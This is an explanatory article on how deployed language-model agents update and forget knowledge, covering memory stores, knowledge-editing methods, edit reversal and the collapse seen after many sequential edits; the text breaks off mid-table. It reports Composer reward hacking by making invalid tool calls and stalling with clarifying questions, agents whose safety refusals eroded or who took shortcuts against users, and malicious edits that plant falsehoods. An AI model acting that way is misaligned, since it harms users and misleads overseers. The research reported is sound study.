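# Updating and Forgetting Knowledge in Deployed Language Model Agents: Reliability, Safety and Reversibility

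## Where a deployed agent keeps its knowledge, and how it changes

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces the text likely to follow. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, together with the memory, instructions and procedures it uses. It might search a database, send an email or pay out money. Companies now run agents for months in customer service, software development and office work. During that time, policies change, staff correct mistakes, and customers ask for their data to be returned or erased. Updating an agent means making it act on new knowledge, and forgetting means making it stop acting on old knowledge.

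A deployed agent's knowledge is stored in four places: the model's weights, the text in its current context, external memory, and stored procedures. Neither updating nor forgetting is a single operation, because changing one of these leaves the other three unchanged unless someone arranges otherwise. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses "always-on" for an agent whose behavior depends on state it accumulated earlier, beyond the current prompt. An agent that runs once a day is always-on in this sense if it acts on what it saved the day before, but an agent that runs continuously and erases everything between requests is not.

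For example, an online shop with a customer service agent cuts its return window from 30 days to 14. A manager adds the new figure to the agent's instructions, but the old one remains in three other places. The developer fine-tuned the model on past support conversations, so the weights make 30 days the more likely answer. A summary in the agent's memory, drawn from hundreds of old tickets, gives the window as 30 days. The saved refund procedure pays out if the order is less than 30 days old. In the same week, a customer asks the shop to delete her address, which appears in her customer record and in a note the agent wrote after a chat about a lost parcel.

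### Weights

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. IBM's *What is continual learning?* describes the traditional sequence, in which developers train a model on a large fixed dataset, test it and then deploy it. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples to suit it to a particular job. It changes a great many weights by small amounts, and those weights also serve other purposes, so the shop's developer can't look up "refund window" in the weights and find 30.

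An adapter is a small add-on set of weights that developers train while the original weights stay fixed. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin tables of numbers to one large table in the model. If the large table is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin ones are eight numbers wide, the developer trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, and can detach them later. Knowledge editing is more targeted. A researcher computes a small change to the weights that should alter one fact or a few. Whether anyone can undo that change later depends on how the researcher made it and what they kept.

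A developer writes knowledge to the weights through a training run or a computed edit, and updates it by applying another on top. To change an answer to 14 days, the developer trains on conversations that give 14 days until the model gives that answer instead of the old one. The developer cannot erase a fact from the weights like a row from a table, but can go back to an older copy of the weights, detach an adapter, retrain without the unwanted data, or attempt unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on certain data.

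In most products, only the developer or the company that supplies the model can change the model's weights. Users contribute indirectly when their conversations become training data. Some research systems update the weights without the developer's involvement. One example is Absolute Zero, a method in which one model both sets coding tasks and trains on its attempts to solve them. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models trained this way in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. A change to the weights lasts until someone replaces them, and it affects every customer who uses that copy of the model.

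### The text in front of the model

At each step the model reads a limited amount of text, called the context window. It contains the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, results from tools, and whatever the surrounding software has fetched. The developer, the user, the agent itself, or a stranger whose web page the agent opens can update it by adding text. Leaving text out of the next call to the model deletes it from the context window.

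By default this knowledge lasts for one call. It seems to last longer because software saves it and sends it again. OpenAI's Conversations API, for example, keeps messages, tool calls and tool results in durable objects that an application can reuse across sessions and devices. *Agent memory*, a guide to the products of 2026 from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), notes that when a user states a preference and later reverses it, both versions can stay in the transcript, and the model or the application has to work out which one counts. The same problem can affect the manager's new line about 14 days. The software sends that line with every call, but the same call may also include a retrieved summary that says 30.

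When a conversation exceeds the context window, many products apply compaction, which replaces older text with a summary. Anthropic offers server-side compaction in beta. Details that the summary omits may be effectively lost, and the summary can keep a wrong conclusion while dropping the text that would have shown it was wrong.

### External memory

External memory consists of records outside the weights: notes, databases, search indexes. Retrieval connects them to the model. Software searches the records for those that bear on the current request, often by similarity of meaning, and copies the best matches into the context window. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the whole arrangement as two equations:

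aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

In the first, the model π chooses an action a from the current input x, the records R that it reads from memory M, and its goals g. In the second, the function U produces the next state of memory from the old state, the input, the action, the observed result o and any reward signal r. Because each action depends on memory and also affects its next state, one bad write can, as Du notes, pollute memory for many steps.

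Besides appending records, U may summarize them, remove duplicates, settle contradictions and delete. Designs differ in who or what controls these operations. Some developers hard-code rules, such as a summary every so many turns or an expiry date on each record. Others let the model choose when to call memory functions, and a third group trains the model to manage its memory by rewarding good results. Users can often add, correct or remove records too. But in the second and third designs, the agent can write to its own memory without a person reviewing the entry, which lasts until a rule, a person or the agent removes it.

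External records such as the shop's summary are still the easiest durable store to govern. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares the kinds of memory on the same questions and rates external records strongest on provenance (the recorded source of an item), permissions and deletion logs, and memory inside the model weakest on auditing and deletion. A developer at the shop can open the summary, change 30 to 14 and see that the change took effect.

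Stored knowledge is hard to change because memory systems make new records from old ones. Du gives the example of a returns agent that, after hundreds of requests, may condense them into a rule that customers who received damaged goods within seven days qualify for express replacement. This rewriting of many records into fewer, more general ones is called consolidation, and Du considers current methods for it fragile and hard to validate. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) adds that such maintenance can change whether information survives, who it seems to come from and what the agent may use it for. For example, consolidation could turn an exception that a manager granted to one customer into policy. Deletion is also difficult because changing a record doesn't change the ones made from it. Removing the customer's address from her record leaves the note about the lost parcel unchanged.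 Researchers have studied forgetting less than retrieval. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 deal with retrieval and 66 with forgetting, although the search deliberately favored topics like forgetting.

### Stored procedures

A stored procedure, which products usually call a skill or a workflow, is a saved set of steps that the agent can reuse. It may be code, a written checklist or a plan template. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, saved each successful routine as runnable JavaScript with a plain English description, and later combined the routines for new tasks.

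A developer can write a procedure, or the agent can derive one from a successful run. An update edits or replaces the file and a deletion removes it, but neither changes copies elsewhere or other procedures that rely on the same steps. Like external memory, a procedure lasts until someone or something changes it, but it also specifies actions for the agent to carry out. The shop's agent may read the manager's line, correctly tell a customer that the window is 14 days, then run the old refund procedure and issue a refund on day 20. A tester who only reads the conversation would miss the error.

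Checkpoints save the state of an unfinished run so that it can resume after a crash or a pause for approval. If the refund policy changes while a refund is waiting for approval, the run may resume with the old refund window in its plan. Developers intend this state to expire with the run, whereas they intend skills to influence future work, and AAIF recommends separate rules for the two.

### What products now change as a matter of routine

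Writing to files and external memory is an ordinary product feature in 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads standing instructions that people write in a file, and it also writes its own notes from the corrections and preferences it encounters. OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, can prompt its model to save important information to memory files before compaction. Mem0, a memory service for developers, extracts facts from conversations and organizes them by conversation, session, user or organization. AAIF warns against mixing instructions written by people with notes written by the agent, because a convention that a project's maintainers approved should carry more authority than something the agent inferred.

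Retraining the weights from live use is rarer, but at least one widely used product, Cursor's coding model Composer, is retrained this way several times a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, which Cursor had online by late March 2026, describes the process. It uses reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward. Each cycle collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' interactions with the current version, turns the users' responses into rewards, and adjusts all the weights. The new version must pass a set of tests before it goes live. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, the method raised the share of edits that stayed in the user's code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

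The same account describes two unintended behaviors. At first the engineers discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Because these calls were never penalized, Composer learned to make them on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because the reward did not penalize it for code it had not written. Monitoring of the live product caught this second problem while editing rates were falling, and the engineers changed the reward. Cursor first used the approach on Tab, its autocomplete model, and reported that releasing a version and collecting the next batch of data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

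Companies are starting to sell this kind of retraining. MediaPost, a trade publication, reports that the startup Trajectory retrains models weekly from product use and aims for hourly updates or faster. Its early customers include Decagon, which makes customer service agents. Baseten, a model hosting company, built a pipeline with Trajectory that deploys a newly trained LoRA adapter within minutes, and it expects a single product to run different variants for different customers. According to AI Engineer's *Trajectory*, a short company profile, customers choose which data enters training, and each update passes their own tests and approvals before release.

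These are mostly the companies' own descriptions, which are better evidence that the practice exists than of how common it is. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* still treats continuous weight updates as the harder step, and suggests they will be adopted first where volume is high and feedback is clear. Customer service fits that description fairly well.

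### What lasting state does to a safety test

The safety argument for an agent that resets after every task is that it will behave as it did in testing if the current prompt is clean and the agent has permission for its current tool calls. Ding and colleagues argue that this no longer holds once saved state can shape or authorize later actions, because the harmful element may already be in the store when an innocent request arrives. The shop could test its agent on launch day, find no problems, and still know little about how the agent will behave after six months of saving notes.

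This is hard to measure. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from one mailbox at the energy company Enron. Violations accumulated over time, but they also accumulated for an agent with no memory, because the later emails were more sensitive. To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers gave streams of ordinary office work to agents with eight different memory designs, saved a copy of each agent's memory every 200 interactions, and tested each copy with the same 40 requests. They counted a violation only if the agent misbehaved with its memory, behaved safely without it, and produced unsafe content that they could trace to a retrieved record.

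Violations generally rose as memory grew, even with no attacker involved. Designs that searched widely through old records reached violation rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on the two synthetic workloads, a medical practice and a university registrar's office. A design that kept only recent material stayed at about 0.1 to 0.2. Shuffling the interactions did not remove the trend, which suggests that the amount of content matters more than its order. The researchers built a stress set from requests that had already gone wrong in a pilot run, so these rates are not forecasts for a real office. Rates for randomly chosen requests were lower but showed the same rise.

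Al-Tawaha and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in agents that keep plain text files on a developer's machine. They padded the memory with up to 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated work, then gave the agents ordinary tasks that could expose passwords. Exposure rose in all seven combinations of model and platform, with the smallest rise for Claude Opus 4.6, and no agent flagged the problem.

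An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from its memory. Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent strategies distilled from three rounds of its own earlier work, without changing its weights, and its refusal rate on harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. They also wrote 40 short histories for agents in sales, service, medicine and finance, in which a shortcut had led to good feedback. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of 2025 took the shortcut against the interests of the user or the business. For example, a service agent started offering refunds nobody had asked for, because past refunds went with happy customers. The histories were designed to tempt the agents, so the 60% figure is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. But a shop that records customer ratings next to refund decisions is building up much the same history.

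*When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) describes how this drift can start when an agent turns a one-off request into a standing default. As a result, the agent asks for confirmation less often, uses more powerful tools, or skips checks on risky actions. For example, if a manager once tells the shop's agent to pay a refund without waiting for approval, the agent may save a note that doesn't say the instruction was for one order.

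Retesting only when the memory changes is also not enough, because the four places interact. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) replaced the model that maintained an agent's memory at session 30 of 50 and compared the result with a run that kept the original model. Stores that agents searched by retrieval barely changed. Some memories that the model continually rewrote lost many more facts than in the comparison run, up to 64 percentage points more, and a model that was stronger overall could lose more than a weaker one. A shop that upgrades its model would therefore have to test the new model with the existing memory before switching.

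## When a change to the weights can be undone

Changes to a model's weights are often considered permanent. Du says one reason most deployed agents keep facts such as a user's birthday in external stores is that no one can say where in the weights such a fact sits. Ding and colleagues add that a matrix of weights has no place for a tombstone, the note a database can keep to show that a deleted record existed and no longer counts. They reviewed work on memory held in weights and found no method that could trace a behavior to the update that caused it and revert that update without replaying the training history.

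A developer can easily go back to an earlier version of the weights, but removing one change while keeping later ones is much harder. Suppose the shop's developer changes the weights on three successive Mondays. She teaches the model the 14-day window, then a list of discontinued products, then a calmer way of answering complaints. In the fourth week she learns that the product list was wrong. If she saved a snapshot of the weights before the second Monday, she can load it. This restoration gives her exactly the model she had that day, but she loses the calmer answers too. Selective removal would take out the product list and keep the calmer answers. She can't do that with the snapshot alone, because she trained the third change into a model that already contained the second.

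### Why one edit cannot simply be subtracted

Knowledge editing shows the difficulty most clearly, because each change follows a single formula. In the methods known as locate-then-edit, a researcher finds a layer where the model seems to look up facts, then computes a change to one matrix in that layer. The standard example is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from 2022. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, give its update, which in slightly simpler notation is:

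W′ = W + (v∗ − Wk) kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

- W is the matrix before the edit, and W′ the matrix after it.
- k, the key, is the list of numbers that represents the question inside the model, such as "The shop's return window is". ROME averages it over several random opening phrases so that the edit also works in other contexts.
- v∗, the value, is the output that leads the model to the new answer, "14 days".
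- Wk is what the matrix currently produces for that key, so v∗ − Wk is the error to correct.
- C summarizes how keys vary across a large sample of ordinary text. Its inverse, C⁻¹, steers the change away from directions that ordinary keys use heavily.
- kᵀ is the key written as a row. Dividing by kᵀC⁻¹k scales the change so that the new matrix turns k into exactly v∗.

The change is a column multiplied by a row, which is what "rank-one" means.

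A matrix with a single row, w, is enough to show why edits are hard to separate. It maps each key to one number. We take C to be the identity matrix, so it drops out of the formula.

| Step | w | Output for key (1,0) | Output for key (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Edit 1 sets the output for (1,0) to 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Edit 2 sets the output for (1,1) to 3 | (2, 1) | 2 | 3 |
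| Subtract edit 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Instead, replay edit 2 alone from the start | (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 | 3 |

Edit 2 should set the output for its key to 3, but edit 1 has already raised that output to 1. The error is therefore 2, and the formula adds 2 × (1,1)/2 = (1,1), which also moves edit 1's output from 1 to 2. Subtracting edit 1 then takes away (1,0), and edit 2's output falls from 3 to 2. If edit 2 were applied starting from zero, the error would be 3 and the formula would add (1.5, 1.5). Removing one edit exactly therefore requires replaying the edits that came after it.

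Subtracting edit 1 does work when the keys don't overlap. If edit 2 had used the key (0,1), the result would have been (1,3), and subtracting edit 1 would have left (0,3), exactly what edit 2 produces alone. Real keys usually overlap somewhat. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaEdit*, split each edit into a column, which determines what the edit adds to the output, and a row, which determines which keys trigger it. They found that the wrong keys trigger edits much less in AlphaEdit, a newer method, than in MEMIT, an extension of ROME that writes many facts at once. Subtraction should therefore come closer to the right answer with AlphaEdit, but it still wouldn't be exact, partly because these methods also compute v∗ using the model as the earlier edits left it.

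The shop's developer can do the replay if she has a snapshot from before the unwanted edit and a log of every later edit, in order, with its settings. For any safety-critical or privacy-sensitive use, Han and colleagues recommend keeping provenance records and edit logs outside the model and testing whether an update changed only what it was meant to.

Replaying training is harder when the data comes from live use. Each of Cursor's training cycles for Composer uses conversations with the version then in service. To remove the influence of one batch, Cursor would have to rerun every later cycle, but the users in those cycles were responding to a model that had already learned from that batch. A rerun on the recorded conversations would remove the batch itself but keep some of its indirect influence, because nobody can collect the conversations users would have had with a model that never trained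 on it.

### Reversing edits without the original weights

Sometimes there is no snapshot or log, as when a company downloads a model that a stranger has edited to plant a falsehood. Researchers have therefore tried to find and reverse edits using only the edited model.

Edited facts can be detected under favorable conditions. In *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026), a small classifier could identify facts that ROME and MEMIT had changed in GPT2-XL, a model from 2019. But *Position* (2025), a paper on the dangers of knowledge editing, points out that such classifiers need labeled training examples and a list of facts to check, and that they can do badly when the facts differ from those in training. A company that suspects its model has been edited may not know which facts to check.

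*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents methods that need no such list. Its reversal method uses singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered from largest to smallest. A ROME edit makes one fact unusually prominent, so it tends to sit in the largest pieces, and dropping a few of those removes much of the edit. Dropping pieces also helps detect edits. When GPT-J continued random text with varying numbers of pieces dropped, the edited model gave 2.46 different continuations on average, compared with 1.37 for the original.

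The researchers tested reversal on 310 ROME edits, one at a time, and counted a success when the model's next token matched the original model's. The best success rates were 94% for GPT2-XL, 80% for GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and 63% for Qwen2.5 7B. These are small models from 2019 to 2024. The researchers chose how many pieces to drop by comparing the results with the original model, which a real defender wouldn't have, although success rates leveled off after the first several pieces.

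Removing an edit does not always restore the model's original answer. About a quarter of the edits to Qwen2.5 remained after the attempt to undo them. For example, the model still named Nissan as the maker of the BMW 5 Series. Llama 3 stopped answering that Tim Tebow plays soccer, but it gave his team as the New York Jets, while the original model had said the Mets.

Edits by other methods were harder to reverse. The researchers reversed at most 55% of single MEMIT edits on Qwen2.5 and 75% on Mistral 7B, and these rates fell to 47% and 67% when they wrote 1,000 facts at once. They reversed up to 64% of AlphaEdit's changes to Llama 3, but only after dropping more than 2,000 pieces. Youssef and colleagues also trained a model to read the planted answer directly from the edited weights. It succeeded for 91% to 99% of ROME edits but fewer than 3% of AlphaEdit edits, which they attribute to AlphaEdit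 making the new fact less prominent. The methods that developers would prefer for their precision can therefore also leave less evidence for an investigator.

Dropping the largest pieces removes every edit in the matrix, including the useful ones. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, try to remove only chosen edits. They keep the largest pieces and attach a gate, a number between 0 and 1, to each entry in those pieces. They train the gates so that the model's answers on the chosen facts match those it gives with the largest pieces removed, which serve as estimates of the old answers. A penalty limits the disturbance to the rest of each prompt. For comparison, they also use AlphaEdit to write these estimates over the new answers.

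The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B after 100 edits, of which they reversed 50. "Restored" is the percentage of reversed facts on which the model agreed with the original model, and "kept" is the percentage of the other 50 on which it still agreed with the edited model. CounterFact and ZsRE are standard sets of test facts. Before any reversal, the edited model already agreed with the original on between 3% and 28% of the facts to be reversed.

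| Edits made with | Test facts | Gates: restored | Gates: kept | Overwriting: restored | Overwriting: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | CounterFact | 76 | 84 | 76 | 91 |
| ROME | ZsRE | 73 | 87 | 61 | 86 |
| MEMIT | CounterFact | 59 | 55 | 59 | 77 |
| MEMIT | ZsRE | 47 | 49 | 38 | 47 |
| AlphaEdit | CounterFact | 50 | 57 | 51 | 79 |
| AlphaEdit | ZsRE | 41 | 49 | 40 | 46 |

Selective reversal works fairly well here for ROME, which changes one layer, and poorly for the two methods that spread a change over several layers. Results also depend on the model. On Mistral 7B, the gates restored 97% of MEMIT's ZsRE edits and kept 85% of the rest. Overwriting, a much simpler method, kept more of the other edits than the gates did in all three CounterFact rows. It did worse on ZsRE in several other combinations of model and method, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the lack of information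 about earlier edits and facts that share a subject.

Reversing fewer edits at once does less damage. With SimIE, another single-layer method, the gates kept 93% of the other CounterFact edits in Llama 3 when they reversed one fact at a time, and 80% when they reversed 50. But Jiang and colleagues assume that someone has already identified the edits to reverse, so any mistake in detection carries over to the reversal. A company with a suspect model would do much better to get a clean copy from the original supplier than to use any of these methods, though it would then have to reapply its own changes.

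### Adapters and recurrent memories

A change is easier to undo when an adapter stores it outside the original matrix. With LoRA, a layer computes W₀x + BAx, where W₀ is the original matrix and BA the adapter, so switching off BA restores the original behavior exactly. But if the shop's developer put all three Monday changes into one adapter, she can only remove them together. Ding and colleagues note that PEAM, which trains a separate adapter for each category of skill, confines a bad update to one adapter. Discarding that adapter still loses the good lessons in the same category. With the adapters that Baseten deploys with Trajectory, a developer could remove one customer's adapter without affecting another's, but could not remove the influence of a single conversation within an adapter.

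In *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA*, Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026) take this further by giving every edit its own adapter. Their system, SoLA, trains each adapter on top of the unchanged base model, freezes the adapter, and stores it with keys computed from the inputs that should trigger it. When a request arrives, the software looks for the nearest stored key. If that key is close enough, the software applies the matching adapter; otherwise the base model answers alone. To revoke an edit, the developer deletes its keys. In terms of the worked example, every edit starts from (0,0), so removing one leaves the others correct.

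SoLA depends on its keys staying fixed. In MELO, an earlier system, each new edit could shift the centers of the groups that matched requests to adapters. Luo and colleagues found that the more often these centers moved, the more often MELO chose the wrong adapter, and its accuracy fell on both edited and unedited material. On ZsRE questions with the model T5, SoLA scored 0.73 out of 1 on edited facts and 0.99 on unedited ones, slightly above MELO's 0.72 and 0.98. These scores measure how well edits take hold and how little else changes, but not how completely a revoked edit is removed.

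The routing that makes SoLA's edits reversible can also make errors. If a customer asks about returns in unusual words, the question may fall outside the matching distance and get the old answer of 30 days. SoLA also picks only one adapter per request, so an edit for the 14-day window and another for a Christmas extension couldn't both apply to the same question. Luo and colleagues tested SoLA on BERT, T5 and GPT2-XL, models from 2018 and 2019 that are far smaller than those behind today's agents.

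Recurrent memories, at the other extreme, hold a fixed-size block of numbers, and after each observation the model computes a new block from the old one and the observation. This saves space. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026), which studies agents that learn by trial and error, a summary memory of this kind took up 249.9 KB at 4,000 steps, about a hundredth of the 24.58 MB needed for the full history. *Supervising Recurrent Vision Transformers from Bottlenecked Context* (2026) points out that the model has to select what to retain at every step, and that whatever it leaves out is lost. The information it retains is hard to remove, because the block mixes each observation with all the others.

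Ding and colleagues call this kind of memory irreversible. That is true of the block alone, but the block is small enough to copy regularly. Saving a snapshot every 100 steps would take about 10 MB over the 4,000 steps, less than half the size of the full history. A developer could then restore a snapshot made before the unwanted observation and replay everything that came after it. She would need to have kept that later material, which means storing much of the history that the recurrent memory was supposed to replace.

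### Whether useful adaptation has to be reversible

Ding and colleagues build a general argument on these difficulties. In their view, adaptation is "net-positive" only on one condition. When a regression appears, meaning that something that used to work has stopped working, the system must be able to trace it to a particular update, de-authorize that update and undo it. To de-authorize an update is to stop the agent from acting on it, even if a record of it remains. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

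1. An agent that keeps learning has to take on new knowledge without damaging what already works. Writing and updating bring in the new knowledge, while validation, auditing and forgetting protect the old.
2. Some updates help at first and do harm later. A saved skill fails after conditions change, or a lesson for new tasks interferes with old ones.
3. Rising average scores can hide the harm.
4. An agent that can write but can't find and withdraw a harmful update therefore accumulates risk even while its scores improve.
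5. So its adaptation counts as net-positive only if someone can trace a regression to the responsible update and revert it, along with anything the agent derived from it.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. For the third, that harm can build up unseen, Ding and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model repeatedly consolidated an agent's text memory. The memory helped at first but eventually left the agent worse off than it would have been with no memory. They attribute the harm to how much the model had written, not to any single bad entry. This supports the premise but weakens the conclusion, because there was no specific update to identify. Restoring an earlier version of the whole memory would have helped more than undoing any single update.

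A developer can fix a regression without knowing its cause by restoring the last version that didn't have it. How much she loses depends on how quickly she notices. Suppose she updates the model every week and the update in week 12 is harmful. If she notices in week 20, restoring the version from week 11 discards eight good updates along with the bad one, whereas she would lose only the bad one if her tests caught it in week 12. Saved versions also help her find the cause. With nine suspect updates, she can test the version in the middle, rule out the half that can't contain the fault, and repeat. This takes at most four tests if the fault stays once it appears. She can then restore the version from week 11 and reapply the eight good updates, which removes only the harmful one but requires storage and computing time.

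When Cursor's Composer model began asking questions to put off risky edits, the engineers changed the reward and kept training, without needing to restore earlier weights. This is the company's own account of one fault, but it shows that further training with a corrected reward can be enough when monitoring is quick and the fault is easy to recognize.

The average benefit can also be large enough without any reversal. Suppose an update corrects 50 answers in every thousand and breaks five. The net gain is 45, even if nobody ever traces the five. An update can be net-positive whether or not anyone can undo any part of it, so the claim of Ding and colleagues, read literally, is false. In practice, it matters whether the developer has measured the right things. Five clumsy replies and five disclosures of a customer's address add the same amount to an error count, and the balance may shift as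 further updates build on this one.

Ding and colleagues also make the weaker, more defensible claim that if a system can't revert a harmful update, its developer has not shown that its improvements accumulate under control, however high its scores. This matters most where one bad update can do serious harm before anyone notices. The shop's developer can reasonably train a calmer tone into the base weights, keep weekly snapshots and judge the agent by its average performance. She has much less reason to put the refund rule there, because if it turns out to be wrong, she will want to withdraw it the same day and keep everything else. She can do that reliably only if the rule is in its own adapter or outside the weights.

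## How repeated changes to the weights accumulate side effects

Researchers can correct one fact in a small open model within seconds by changing its weights, often with reported success rates above 95%. But a shop changes its prices, policies and products all year, so each correction is made to a model that earlier ones have already altered. Side effects that may be too small to notice after one edit can accumulate until, after a thousand edits, the model no longer writes sensible sentences.

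### What researchers measure

Five measures recur in work on knowledge editing:

- Edit success is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer to the original question.
- Generalization is the share after which it also gives the new answer to a rephrasing, such as "How long do I have to send this back?"
- Locality is the share of unrelated answers that stay the same, such as the shop's delivery times.
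- Retention is the share of earlier edits that still work after later ones.
- General ability is the model's score on standard tests of skills such as reading, reasoning and grammar.

The scoring rules can be lenient. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, count an edit as a success if the model rates the new answer as more probable than the old one. If an edit changed "30 days" to "14 days", a model that gave "14 days" a 2% chance and "30 days" a 1% chance would pass, even if it actually replied "21 days". On the CounterFact test set, the usual locality score also compares two answers, so random guessing scores about 50 on success, generalization and locality. The researchers combine the three scores with a harmonic mean, which one bad score lowers sharply. For example, scores of 100, 100 and 10 give 25. They compute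 the scores after the last edit, so the results also reflect whether earlier edits lasted.

Locality can mislead when it is the only measure. An edit that does nothing has perfect locality, but an edit that badly damages the model can have it too. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) edited GPT2-XL to say that Microsoft, not Apple, makes the program Motion. The edited model passed the locality check but scored 55% on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning on which guessing scores 50%.

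High scores on single edits are also a poor guide to how a method performs over a long series. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta and colleagues used ROME to write 5,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J in two ways. When each edit started from a fresh copy of the model, the combined score was 89, but this produces 5,000 models with one edit each, which nobody deploys. When all the edits went into the same copy, one after another, the score was 58.

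### The sudden collapses of 2024

In 2024 Yang and colleagues found that even one edit could ruin a model. They used ROME to edit CounterFact facts one at a time, always starting from the original model, and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity was normally between 37 and 68 for their three models, but it exceeded 1,000 in 77 of the edited versions of GPT2-XL, 85 of GPT-J and 21 of Llama 2 7B. The worst edited version of GPT-J scored 52% on PIQA, down from 75% before the edit. In the two GPT models, the harmful edits mostly concerned a single common word at the start of the prompt, such as "Canada".

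Gupta and colleagues traced these collapses to a discrepancy in ROME's original code. The published formula uses the averaged key, k, throughout. In some places the code used the key of the plain prompt instead, written here as k°, so that the change it made was:

(v∗ − Wk°) kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k°)

The divisor is always positive when both sides use the same key, but it can come close to zero when the keys differ, which makes the change to the weights very large. This may be why words at the start of a prompt caused problems. Such a word has nothing before it in the plain prompt, but the averaged key is computed with other text before it, so the two keys can differ a lot.

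Using one key throughout made the changes orders of magnitude smaller in the problem cases, and the score for the same 5,000 edits in sequence rose from 58 to 80. A gradual decline remained, with locality at 60 after the whole sequence, compared with 81 when each edit had its own copy of the model. The faulty code also can't explain why other methods fail. Yang and colleagues made 107 ordinary edits in a row to Llama 2 with MEND, which trains a second network to compute edits, and separately with a form of fine-tuning. The model's PIQA score fell from 78% to 52% with MEND and to 58% with fine-tuning.

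### Why the damage builds up

One explanation for the gradual decline is that the edited matrices grow in norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In a study of 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, Gupta and colleagues found that the norm of the edited matrices increased with every edit, doubling with AlphaEdit and rising more than tenfold with MEMIT. Each layer of the model adds its output to a running total that later layers read, so a layer with larger weights contributes a larger share. After the MEMIT edits, the five edited layers accounted for 85% of the total by size, leaving only a small share for the other layers' outputs.

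The same researchers found that edits raise the probability of the new answer more than necessary. The unedited Llama 3 assigned an average probability of 49% to facts it had already learned. The new fact had a probability of 77% after a MEMIT edit and 99% after an edit with EMMET, a version of ROME that handles batches.

Edits also interfere with one another. In the worked example with a one-row matrix, the second edit moved the first edit's output from 1 to 2. Over many edits such errors add up. If edit i consists of a column αᵢ multiplied by a row βᵢᵀ, then all the other edits together add this to the output for edit e, whose key is kₑ:

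∑ (βᵢᵀkₑ) αᵢ, over every i except e

The size of this sum depends on how strongly the wrong key triggers each edit and on whether the columns point the same way. A thousand equal errors add up to a thousand times a single error if they all point the same way, but only about 32 times if they are at right angles to one another. Cao and colleagues found that edit success falls sharply once this kind of noise passes a threshold, so a model can look stable for a long time before it fails. Once the disturbance from past edits grows large, their method, DeltaEdit, keeps each new column nearly at right angles to the earlier ones.

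A third explanation concerns a matrix's dominant singular directions, which are the directions of its largest rank-one pieces. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt weight matrices in Llama 3 8B from only the largest pieces. Pieces that made up 5% of the sum of all the pieces' sizes recovered about 63% of the model's performance on GLUE, a set of language tests. The large pieces were also far more sensitive than the small ones to random disturbances of equal strength.

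Zhang and colleagues then made 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds. Edit success and general ability held up for about ten rounds but had almost entirely collapsed by the twentieth. By then the dominant directions had turned nearly 90 degrees from where they began. Performance was already falling fast after round 10, but the researchers' overall measure of drift dropped sharply only after about round 15, so the timing doesn't prove that the rotation caused the collapse.

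The three explanations overlap. Edits whose columns point the same way can interfere with each other while also enlarging the matrix and turning its main directions, so a repair aimed at one problem tends to reduce the others. When Zhang and colleagues protected the dominant directions of GPT-J during 10,000 MEMIT edits, the norm of one edited matrix rose from 106 to only 163, compared with 20,947 without protection. The experiments show that limiting this damage helps, but they don't establish which problem comes first.

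### Repairs that last for thousands of edits

Gupta and colleagues used their findings to build ENCORE, which changes MEMIT in two ways. It stops strengthening an edit once the new answer is the most probable one in every context it optimizes over, and it penalizes distance between the edited matrix and the original. REVIVE, from Zhang and colleagues, filters the edits made by existing methods. It rewrites each edit in terms of the original matrix's singular directions and deletes every part that involves the dominant ones.

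Both teams made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. The table gives their CounterFact scores after the last edit. The MEMIT baselines differ because the teams ran separate experiments.

| Model | Edit success | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7 | 9 | 90 |
| MEMIT (ENCORE experiment) | 50 | 49 | 51 |
| ENCORE | 89 | 78 | 60 |
| MEMIT (REVIVE experiment) | 62 | 55 | 48 |
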